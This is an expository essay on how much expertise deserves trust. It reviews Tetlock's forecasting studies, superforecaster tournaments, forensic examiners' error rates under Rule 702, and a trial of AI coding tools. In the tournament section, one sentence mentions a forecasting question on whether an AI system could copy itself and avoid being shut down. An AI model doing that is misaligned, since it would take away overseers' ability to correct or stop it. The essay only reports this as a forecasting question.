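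Caplan also argued, in an earlier Econlib post (2005), that the questions made experts look worse than they are. Tetlock left out questions that experts would consider dumb, which removed the matters they already agree on. If he had asked whether Canada and the United States would go to war within a year, the experts would have beaten the chimpanzee easily. But easy questions would help the more-of-the-same rule just as much. Collins considers that rule a better standard than the chimpanzee, and the experts did not meet it, partly because they gave too much probability to change.

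### Experience, fame and style of thinking

Years of experience did not predict who forecast well, and neither did political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information. Experts were also about as accurate outside their own subject as within it. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that specialists overestimated the chance of rare events by more than non-specialists did.

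Tetlock concluded that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts surprisingly early. In a passage from his book quoted in Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, Tetlock sees no reason to think that leading academics read emerging situations any better than "attentive readers of the New York Times". But the study did not test such readers. Gavin Leech, who co-wrote *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), points out that the people Tetlock called "dilettantes" were experts with doctorates working outside their precise subject. So the study shows that a specialist on Hungary forecasts Hungarian politics little better than a specialist on Brazil does, but not whether the specialist on Hungary does better than a well-read layperson.

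The experts who appeared most in the media tended to be the most overconfident. Tetlock's explanation is that television producers would rather book a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia than one who lists the forces on each side and expects little to change. If he is right, viewers see a biased sample of experts and overestimate how confident experts are.

Style of thinking did predict accuracy. Tetlock borrowed two labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing, such as the power of free markets, and apply it everywhere. "Foxes" know many smaller things, combine conflicting ideas and are less sure of themselves. Gardner and Tetlock report that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" and foxes more likely to say "however". Hedgehogs did worse than the chimpanzee, while foxes did better than it and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same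 rule, though not by much. The statistical models beat both groups.

Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of a theory, and then sees an event that is three times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. By the rule for updating odds, the analyst's confidence should fall to 57%. In Tetlock's data, hedgehogs whose forecasts had failed moved only 19% of the distance they should have, which would leave this analyst at about 76%. Foxes moved 59% of the distance, which would leave the analyst at about 66%. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs moved 80% of the distance and foxes 60%, so a hedgehog with a mixed record can grow more confident over time.

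Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. Others said that the event they predicted had almost happened, or that it would still happen later. Few offered the same excuses for a rival whose prediction had failed. Experience may have done so little for accuracy partly because experts often misremembered or explained away their failed predictions instead of learning from them.

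Open-mindedness has its own risks. Tetlock asked some experts to consider many detailed ways in which Canada might break up or stay together. The probabilities they gave to these scenarios should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158%, and 209% among foxes. When the experts adjusted their figures to total 100%, the foxes' forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. Foxes can imagine more stories about how something could happen, and a vivid story makes an outcome seem more likely.

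### National security officials

Tetlock's experts had no prize to win and no reputation at stake, so some may have answered carelessly. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested a much larger group with a more direct professional interest in judging uncertainty. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners took surveys at four military colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 judgements.

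When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. If half of the statements were true, an official's "90%" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.57 / 0.43, or about 1.3, compared with 21 for the weather forecaster's "90%" in the earlier example.

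The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more probable were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about everything. A group of 775 people recruited online took one of the same surveys and was about as overconfident, so a career in national security had not taught the officials to judge how much they knew.

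Officials might easily have learned to be less overconfident. A randomly chosen group spent two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants before they began. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and almost all of the improvement came from being more cautious. They still did worse than someone who answers "50%" to every question.

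Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Officials answered quickly and on many subjects, so the results reflect their hunches more than their considered work. They were even more overconfident in the 2,546 judgements about future events, though those questions may have been harder. By contrast, in an earlier study that Friedman cites, Canadian intelligence analysts were *under*confident in 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East. An official's offhand remark may therefore deserve much less trust than a report from the official's department.

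### How forecasting tournaments found superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, ran a tournament in which forecasters did have a reason to try hard. Five research teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally looked between a month and a year ahead. One asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could win by getting obvious ones right.

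The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different ways of working. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that training in how to avoid common biases improved forecasts by about 10%, and that working in teams or prediction markets improved them by about another 10%. (In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability.) Better ways of combining the forecasts added 35%. The most successful method ended by moving the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, because each forecaster has only part of the available information and the group as a whole has reason to be more confident than its average member.

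Each year the project called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them into elite teams. Their accuracy then improved, which is strong evidence that their first-year results were more than luck. Some experts had expected the teams to fail, because if 3,000 people predict coin tosses, the best 60 will have impressive records but will do no better than anyone else the next year.

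It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' later improvement was their own, because they also had talented teammates and a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested how the superforecasters would have done without the title. But Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that individual accuracy was also surprisingly consistent over two years among the project's forecasters more generally. They examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events. The participants knew more about politics and scored higher on intelligence tests than most people, so they were not a representative sample of the general public.

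Superforecasters' relevant experience is in forecasting rather than in a particular country or profession. They make hundreds of predictions, state them as probabilities and learn within months how accurate they were. The specialists in Tetlock's first study had worked on their subjects for years without this kind of feedback.

### Whether superforecasters beat specialists

After a 2013 newspaper column, a claim spread that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. Leech and Misha Yagudin traced the evidence and found that it did not support the claim.

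The analysis behind it, by Goldstein and colleagues, used a prediction market where intelligence analysts traded. On the same questions, the Good Judgment Project's best method had an error score about 35% lower than the market's. But that method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, gave more weight to people with better records, and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. Goldstein and colleagues also singled it out only after seeing how about twenty methods had performed. When the volunteers traded in their own market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

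So the 35% may come largely from the arithmetic used to combine the forecasts. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialties, since someone who studies the Horn of Africa could trade on the price of the rouble. Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' predictions, has acknowledged having no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in that study.

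Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few other comparisons. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished one, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of specialists, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Leech and Yagudin were nearly certain that skilled forecasters beat the public. They also suggested, with only 33% confidence, that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly are enough to match the best forecasters.

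Language models have no first-hand experience of politics, so their forecasts offer another check on how much such experience contributes. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave leading models 464 questions from a public forecasting site. The models scored better than the site's general crowd but worse than a group of top forecasters. By spring 2026, the best model was only about 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test, according to Mentat's *The forecasting gap, in Brier points*. Accurate political forecasting therefore does not require first-hand experience of politics, though it may still require somebody's experience, since the models learned from what people with such experience had written.

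### The 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared specialists and superforecasters. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with nearer-term events in the same fields. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants scored.

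Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, about where the third-worst of a hundred participants would be.

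Yet individual participants, including superforecasters, did not beat a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. Leech and Yagudin had been 95% confident that forecasters beat simple models. Many of these questions suited the simple rules, because they concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

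Equal scores overall concealed a large difference over AI. Four questions asked when AI systems would reach certain results, and progress was faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
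| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the specialists had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood AI better. But the questions are closely related, because whatever made models better at one of these tests probably made them better at the others. If they amount to a single question about how fast AI would improve, the ratio is only two to four.

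On climate technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists. The specialists' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while specialists had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. In both fields the specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better for AI but worse for climate technology. Anyone who trusted the group with the better general record in both fields would therefore have relied on the less accurate forecasts in one of them.

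### How far a track record carries

Thirty-eight questions are too few to tell apart people of similar ability. Suppose two forecasters answer the same yes-or-no questions, where the likelier answer always has a 70% chance of being right. One forecaster gives that answer 70%, and the other, who is too cautious, gives it 60%. In the long run they will score 0.21 and 0.22. After 38 independent questions, the worse forecaster will be ahead about 23% of the time. The expected gap between them would reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for ruling out luck, after roughly 340 questions. By the same standard, telling the better forecaster from someone who always says "50%" would take about 84.

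These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. A pundit who correctly predicted a recession, a stock market crash and a rise in unemployment in the same year has made something closer to one good prediction than three. A single famous success, such as foreseeing the collapse of the Soviet Union, is also weak evidence of good judgement, because hundreds of people were making predictions and listeners remember the one who was right.

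Skill seems to carry over between subjects to some extent. LeCompte reports that the people in Tetlock's first study who did well on short-range questions also did well on longer-range ones, and on questions outside their own field. Someone with a good record on elections therefore deserves some extra trust about exchange rates. But the superforecasters earned their title mostly on political questions about the coming year, in which the status quo often holds. A habit of expecting little change would help with such questions but hurt in a fast-changing field, and it may have hurt their forecasts about AI.

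No one has a track record of forecasting events decades away. The 2022 tournament also asked about risks up to the year 2100, and the groups disagreed sharply. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by the end of the century, while AI experts gave 12%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so the more accurate participants did not lean towards either side.

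Despite that result, short-run accuracy may help in judging the distant future, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. If the most accurate participants had all been worried, or all been calm, a listener would have had some reason to agree with them. But they included people from both groups, so their records give no reason to prefer either view.

Even waiting until 2100 might not do much to settle which group forecast better. The superforecasters gave a 97.9% probability to the century ending without a catastrophe, and the AI experts gave 88%. That is a ratio of 1.11, so this outcome would barely favour the superforecasters. A catastrophe would favour the experts much more strongly, by a ratio of nearly six, but that evidence would come too late to be of use.

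### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

One way to make progress on such a dispute is to look for earlier events where the two sides' predictions differ. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they discussed their reasons and searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of these top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the sides.

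The discussion did little to narrow the disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Both draw on real history, and no one has a record of scored forecasts that shows which is the better guide on this question.

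Averaging is a sensible default when a listener cannot tell whose judgement is better, because individual errors partly cancel. In Tetlock's first study, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of the hedgehogs, because some of their extreme forecasts were too high and others too low. The average of the foxes' forecasts beat only about 70% of the foxes, who made fewer extreme mistakes. Averaging cannot correct an error that everyone shares, such as when both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress.

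Specialists can still be very useful to someone who doubts their probabilities. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. Someone who has studied Saudi Arabia for twenty years may be the best person to explain who could stage a coup and what would have to go wrong first. A listener who wants to judge how likely a coup is this year would do better to start with how often similar governments have fallen, and then ask the specialist what is different now.

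## Forensic examiners as expert witnesses

A forensic examiner who says that a bullet came from the defendant's gun may never find out whether that was right, even if the opinion helps send the defendant to prison. For decades, many examiners supported such opinions mainly by describing their training and their years on the job. American judges have had to decide how much weight that background deserves, and researchers have since tested examiners in several fields.

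### Rule 702 and *Kumho Tire*

Ordinary witnesses mostly tell a court what they saw and heard. Experts can also offer opinions, under conditions set by Rule 702 of the federal *Rules of Evidence*. A person can qualify as an expert through experience, without a degree. But the side that calls the expert must also show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case.

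These conditions grew out of three Supreme Court decisions. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) describes the decisions in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for judges. Before 1993, most courts asked only whether a method was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Court told judges to assess the reliability of scientific testimony themselves. It suggested asking whether anyone had tested the method, whether the work had passed peer review, how often the method gave wrong answers, what standards governed its use, and whether the field accepted it. In 1997 the Court added that judges need not admit a conclusion that is connected to the data only by the expert's say-so.

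That left open whether a witness could avoid such questions by relying on experience instead of science. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, though they can choose questions that suit the field. An expert who had once worked for the tyre maker Michelin wanted to testify that a defect had caused a tyre to fail. He had devised his own four-factor test for ruling out other causes, such as too little air, but dismissed the factors that pointed to improper inflation. The trial judge refused to let him testify, and the Supreme Court agreed. The Court said that an expert must show the same intellectual rigour in court as in ordinary professional work, and that nobody had argued this witness would have given Michelin the same conclusion on the same grounds.

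A committee rewrote Rule 702 in 2000 to reflect these decisions. In its note, printed with the *Rules of Evidence*, the committee accepts that experience alone can be a sufficient basis for an opinion. But a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis and how they reliably applied it to the facts, because judges must do more than take "the expert's word for it".

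The note's example of acceptable testimony is a police officer's interpretation of drug dealers' code words. An officer may hear a phrase on a recording and later learn what it meant from an arrest or an informant. The note also cites a 1997 decision that allowed testimony from a handwriting examiner with years of practice who had explained his method in detail, although his explanation could not show how often he was wrong.

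### Why examiners learn little from their cases

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, reviewed methods for deciding whether two patterns have the same source. The patterns included fingerprints, bite marks, and the scratches a gun leaves on a bullet. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) argues that most of these methods depend on the examiner's judgement, because no written rule settles which features matter or how much similarity is enough. Therefore, the only way to learn how accurate such a method is is to give many examiners samples whose source the researchers know and count the mistakes. PCAST calls this a black-box study because it measures examiners' answers without examining how they reached them.

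PCAST accepted that a surgeon's experience might qualify him or her to say whether another surgeon had acted properly. But an examiner's confidence cannot establish how often two different guns leave similar marks. PCAST quotes a judge who compared patterns with pictures. Two portraits may match only in that both faces have two eyes, or they may both be the *Mona Lisa*, and a jury that hears only the word "match" cannot tell which is meant.

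Examiners could learn these frequencies from their cases if they found out afterwards which patterns had the same source. They rarely do, so they lack the feedback that skill requires. A conviction is poor confirmation, because the jury may have relied on the examiner's report.

Suppose an examiner declares 1,000 matches during a career, 20 of them are wrong, and each wrong match has a 2% chance of being discovered. About 67% of examiners with this record (0.98^20) would retire without hearing of a single mistake. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit reasoned as though every mistake is discovered. He testified that the FBI made one error in every 11 million cases, because in 11 years it had made 11 million identifications and knew of one error.

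Some professional standards also rely on the examiner's own certainty. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners allows its members to say that two marks came from the same tool if the marks are in "sufficient agreement". It defines this as enough agreement to make it practically impossible that different tools made them. PCAST objected that this is circular, since the examiner decides what is practically impossible.

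### Bite marks and hairs

Bite-mark examiners are usually dentists who compare an injury with a suspect's teeth. They first have to decide whether the injury is a bite. In one study that PCAST reviewed, 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries. They were unanimous in only 4 cases about whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion.

In a similar Australian study, 15 examiners looked at six injuries, and those with more than twenty years' experience tended to disagree most about which were human bites. One examiner was sure about a photograph: "I know from experience that that's teeth." Another doubted it, saying of the same photograph, "I've never seen anything like that." The study is too small to show that experience makes examiners worse, but a judge who heard only one of these two could easily have found the appeal to experience convincing.

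Examiners also did badly at identifying whose teeth had made a mark. In a 2001 experiment, ten certified examiners compared each bite mark in pigskin with two sets of teeth, and their false-match rate averaged 16%. In a 2010 experiment, some marks came from a biter whose teeth were not among the three sets provided, and certified examiners wrongly chose one of the three in 17% of cases. PCAST thought bite-mark analysis so unlikely to become reliable that it advised against spending much money on improving it.

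The FBI compared hairs under a microscope for years before its scientists could extract DNA from them. DNA testing then gave hair examiners a rare chance to check their past conclusions. In a study published in 2002, FBI scientists reviewed 170 hair samples. Examiners had been unable to tell two hairs apart in 80 cases, and DNA showed that 9 of these pairs (11%) came from different people. The true number may be higher, because the test used mitochondrial DNA, which maternal relatives share and unrelated people sometimes share too.

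The 11% figure measures how often a declared match was wrong, which depends partly on how well the police had chosen their suspects. If detectives had submitted the right person's hair 89% of the time, an examiner who declared every pair a match would have had the same error rate. Researchers would also need to know how often examiners correctly told different people's hairs apart to calculate a likelihood ratio, which the study did not record. The study does show that a jury would have been wrong to treat a microscopic match as near-certain proof. Yet the first results of a later government review of trial transcripts showed that FBI examiners had overstated the evidence or made other scientifically invalid claims in more than 95% of the cases where their testimony had incriminated a defendant.

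### Fingerprints and firearms

Fingerprint examiners did far better. In an Australian experiment, 37 experts and 37 novices compared pairs of prints. Some pairs came from different people but were the most similar found in a national database. The experts wrongly matched only 3 of 444 such pairs, and PCAST notes that they substantially outperformed the novices. Fingerprint examiners are therefore justified in claiming a special skill.

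Studies of fingerprint examiners contradict their claims to be infallible. In the FBI's own black-box study, examiners made one false match in every 604 definite answers about prints from different people. That is impressive, but the error rate is about 18,000 times the one that the former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had given in court. In a study by the Miami-Dade police, examiners made 42 false matches, a rate of one in 24. The researchers thought that 35 of these might be clerical errors, and leaving them out lowers the rate to one in 137. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology objected to removing errors after seeing the results, and clerical errors can also lead to the imprisonment of innocent people.

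Examiners also sometimes change their own conclusions when they see the same prints again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on some of the same prints after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive", which is less worrying than a switch between a match and an exclusion.

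Information about a case can also influence what an examiner sees. After terrorists bombed trains in Madrid in 2004, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print matched Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon who had nothing to do with the attack. After noticing some real similarities, the examiners began to find features in the print that were not there. In a later experiment, a researcher gave five examiners pairs of prints that each had matched years earlier, but said they came from the Madrid mistake. Four of the five no longer called them a match. The experiment was tiny, but it suggests that examiners may make more errors in real cases, where they often know what the police suspect, than in tests.

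For firearms, the results depended heavily on the test's design. In closed-set studies, the gun that fired each bullet is always among the choices, so an examiner can get a perfect score by picking the closest match. In real cases, the right gun may be missing. The Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory with no connection to the police, ran a test in which it often was, and the error rate was about 75 times as high as in the closed-set studies.

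PCAST wanted at least one more study of this quality before it would call firearms comparison scientifically valid. The FBI Laboratory then ran a larger one. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, describe how 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons, using guns and steel ammunition that the researchers had chosen to make the task difficult. The table shows how often examiners declared a match between items from different sources, as a share of their definite answers:

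| Test | Design | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI (2011) | 169 examiners; wrong prints were close hits from a database of 58 million | 6 of 3,628 (0.17%) |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police (2014) | wrong prints not chosen for similarity | 42 of 995 (4.2%) |
| Firearms, four closed-set studies | right gun always among the choices | 2 of 10,207 (0.02%) |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory (2014) | 218 examiners; right gun absent in two thirds of comparisons | 22 of 1,443 (1.5%) |
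| Bullets, Monson and colleagues | right gun absent in about two thirds of comparisons | 20 of 981 (2.0%) |
| Cartridge cases, Monson and colleagues | right gun absent in about two thirds of comparisons | 26 of 1,401 (1.9%) |

Firearms examiners can therefore do much of what they claim, but they make more mistakes than they used to admit. These figures may overstate the profession's accuracy, because the participants were volunteers who knew they were being tested.

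Monson and colleagues found no correlation between examiners' errors and their years of professional experience or type of training. Most examiners made no errors with bullets, while a few made several. In the Ames study, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. A juror would learn more from an examiner's own test results than from the length of the examiner's career, provided the test was long enough. An examiner who makes no false matches in 20 attempts could still have a true error rate as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

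### What to do with "inconclusive"

Examiners can also call a comparison inconclusive, and in the study by Monson and colleagues they did so very often. For bullets from different guns, they gave 20 false matches, 961 correct exclusions and 1,861 inconclusive answers. The researchers counted inconclusive answers as acceptable, which gives a false-match rate of 20 out of 2,842, or 0.7%. PCAST would leave them out of the total, which raises the rate to 20 out of 981, or 2.0%. Counting every inconclusive answer as an error would give an error rate of 66%.

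PCAST defends leaving inconclusive answers out of error rates with an extreme example. If a method gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests, an error rate of 1% would be misleading, since every definite answer was wrong. Juries mostly hear definite answers. But an examiner who cannot tell should say so, and calling this an error would encourage guessing. It is harder to know whether examiners are equally cautious in real cases. An examiner who knows they are being tested can answer "inconclusive" to all the difficult pairs and keep a clean record.

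A likelihood ratio avoids part of this dispute. Examiners declared a match for 76.6% of the bullet pairs from the same gun and 0.70% of those from different guns, a ratio of about 109. Both percentages are calculated from totals that include inconclusive answers. If the other evidence makes it 50% likely that the defendant's gun fired the bullet, a declared match raises this to 99%. But if the police have no other evidence and the gun is one of a thousand that could equally well have fired the bullet, the probability rises only to about 10%.

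An inconclusive answer is evidence too. Examiners gave one for 65% of the pairs from different guns, but for only 20% of those from the same gun. If real cases are similar, "inconclusive" should cut the odds that the defendant's gun fired the bullet to about a third of what they were before. A jury that treats the answer as neutral, or as a match the examiner could not quite prove, is unfair to the defendant.

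### Replies from prosecutors and examiners

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, wrote to President Obama to object to the report's logic. The FBI (2016) began its comments on the report by agreeing that forensic science must meet high standards. But the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, said the council had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet its own criteria.

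PCAST checked that objection by asking the department and others for the missing studies, as it reports in an addendum (PCAST, 2017). It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. None contained a suitable test that changed its conclusions, and the department said it had no further studies to offer.

Other critics argued that tests were not the only way to show that a method works. A committee of fingerprint specialists compared forensic science with medicine, where doctors often rely on experience when no clinical trial exists. PCAST replied that doctors act for the benefit of patients who consent, and that no law requires their methods to meet the standard of reliability that Rule 702 sets for testimony. This explains why doctors may act on untested judgments, but it does not make those judgments accurate. The comparison with medicine weakens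 the examiners' case, because cardiologists also failed to learn from experience that popular heart drugs were killing patients.

The fingerprint committee made a better point when it warned that laboratories might spend their limited research funds on measuring how often examiners err, and have little left for developing methods that depend less on judgement. PCAST agreed that developing such methods could be a sensible priority for fingerprints, where tests had already shown that examiners could do the job. It said that examiners using an untested method could stop testifying until they had developed a better one.

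Some psychologists think the council was too easily satisfied. In *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) accept that fingerprint examiners can be very accurate but note that researchers have published only one more black-box study of them since 2016. They also point out that examiners have no standard method, so the error rates come from people who work in different ways. A juror cannot assume that the rate applies to an examiner who works differently from those in the study.

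### What courts have done

Courts have mostly continued to admit this kind of testimony. The committee that amended Rule 702 in 2000 observed that judges rarely rejected experts. It had to amend the rule again in 2023 because many judges had been admitting opinions with a doubtful basis and leaving juries to decide how much weight to give them. The new wording emphasises that, before admitting an opinion, the judge must find it more likely than not to be reliable.

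Under the 2023 note in the *Rules of Evidence*, forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and judges should get an estimate of the error rate where possible. An examiner can still rely on experience, but should not claim more than the method can support.

Some state courts, which have their own rules, have set similar limits. In 2016 Catharine Easterly, a judge on the District of Columbia's highest local court, wrote that a claim of certainty about such marks has "the same probative value as the vision of a psychic". In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled by four votes to three that an examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that bullets came from the defendant's gun. Examiners may still say whether the marks were consistent with that gun. This limit is reasonable because the tests support a likelihood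 ratio of around a hundred, but not certainty.

Long experience can still be enough when the witness has had a way to learn the right answers. The National Academies describe a 2022 decision that let a Ford engineer identify the make, model and year of a kidnapper's vehicle from surveillance video. The engineer had worked at Ford for nearly three decades and could have checked any guess against the company's designs.

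### How a novice can choose between experts

Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in *Daubert* that the Court was asking judges to become "amateur scientists". The philosopher Alvin Goldman raised the same difficulty in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asking how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He suggested five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the two experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

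A novice who cannot judge a technical argument directly can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other changes the subject. Goldman regarded this as some evidence of who knows more, though a person can learn to debate well without being right. Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they simply repeat one another. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. The old test of general acceptance had this weakness, since bite-mark examiners generally accepted bite-mark analysis. Credentials are only as reliable as the organisation that awards them, and the examiners who wrongly blamed someone in 17% of cases were certified. An expert's interests can reveal a reason to mislead, but an expert with no such reason can still be mistaken.

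Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, because a novice can often check them without understanding the expert's methods. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. Likewise, a judge who knows nothing about bullets can compare an examiner's answers with a list of which gun fired each bullet.

A 2016 murder case in New York State closely matched Goldman's problem. Two computer programs gave different results on whether the defendant had contributed about 1% of the DNA in a sample. The developer of one program later told PCAST that tests were unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his software to implicate the wrong person. The other program's developer agreed that such programs needed testing on different mixtures. A judge would struggle to settle the mathematics, but could ask whether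 anyone had tested the programs on similar samples. PCAST found good evidence that such programs were reliable only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The trial judge excluded the evidence because the testing was insufficient.

A novice who wants to check an examiner's track record should ask who set the test, whether the right answer could have been "none of these", and whether the samples were as difficult as the one in dispute. Examiners often take regular proficiency tests, but the president of the leading American supplier of these tests has said, "Easy tests are favored by the community." A perfect score on an easy test is little evidence of skill, because a poor examiner would probably get one too.

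The best record of examiners' accuracy would come from tests that they do not recognise as tests. By 2016, the Houston Forensic Science Center was including samples with known answers in its firearms examiners' ordinary work. Such tests give judges a more realistic error rate. If the laboratory shares the results with examiners, they also get feedback that their cases do not provide.

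## Programmers' sense of how much AI tools speed them up

Programmers get much better feedback than forensic examiners do. They often learn within minutes whether a program works, and on large projects a colleague usually checks the code before anyone uses it. But a programmer who uses an AI tool doesn't find out how long the same job would have taken without it. Many programmers are nevertheless sure, after months of daily use, that AI makes them faster. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial to test whether it does.

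### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

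The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without:

| Source of the figure | Change in task time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) |

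The developers timed their own work reliably. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their own timings and 25% by the length of the recordings. They could also predict fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They were therefore reliable about how long their work took, and wrong only about how AI had affected that time.

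METR considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero, but even its low end is 22 percentage points from what the developers believed.

### Why doing the work did not correct the belief

On average in the trial, a job that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI. A developer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% was in effect assuming that the same job would have taken 149 minutes by hand. Developers couldn't check that assumption because they did each job only once, and a second attempt would have been quicker because they already knew the job.

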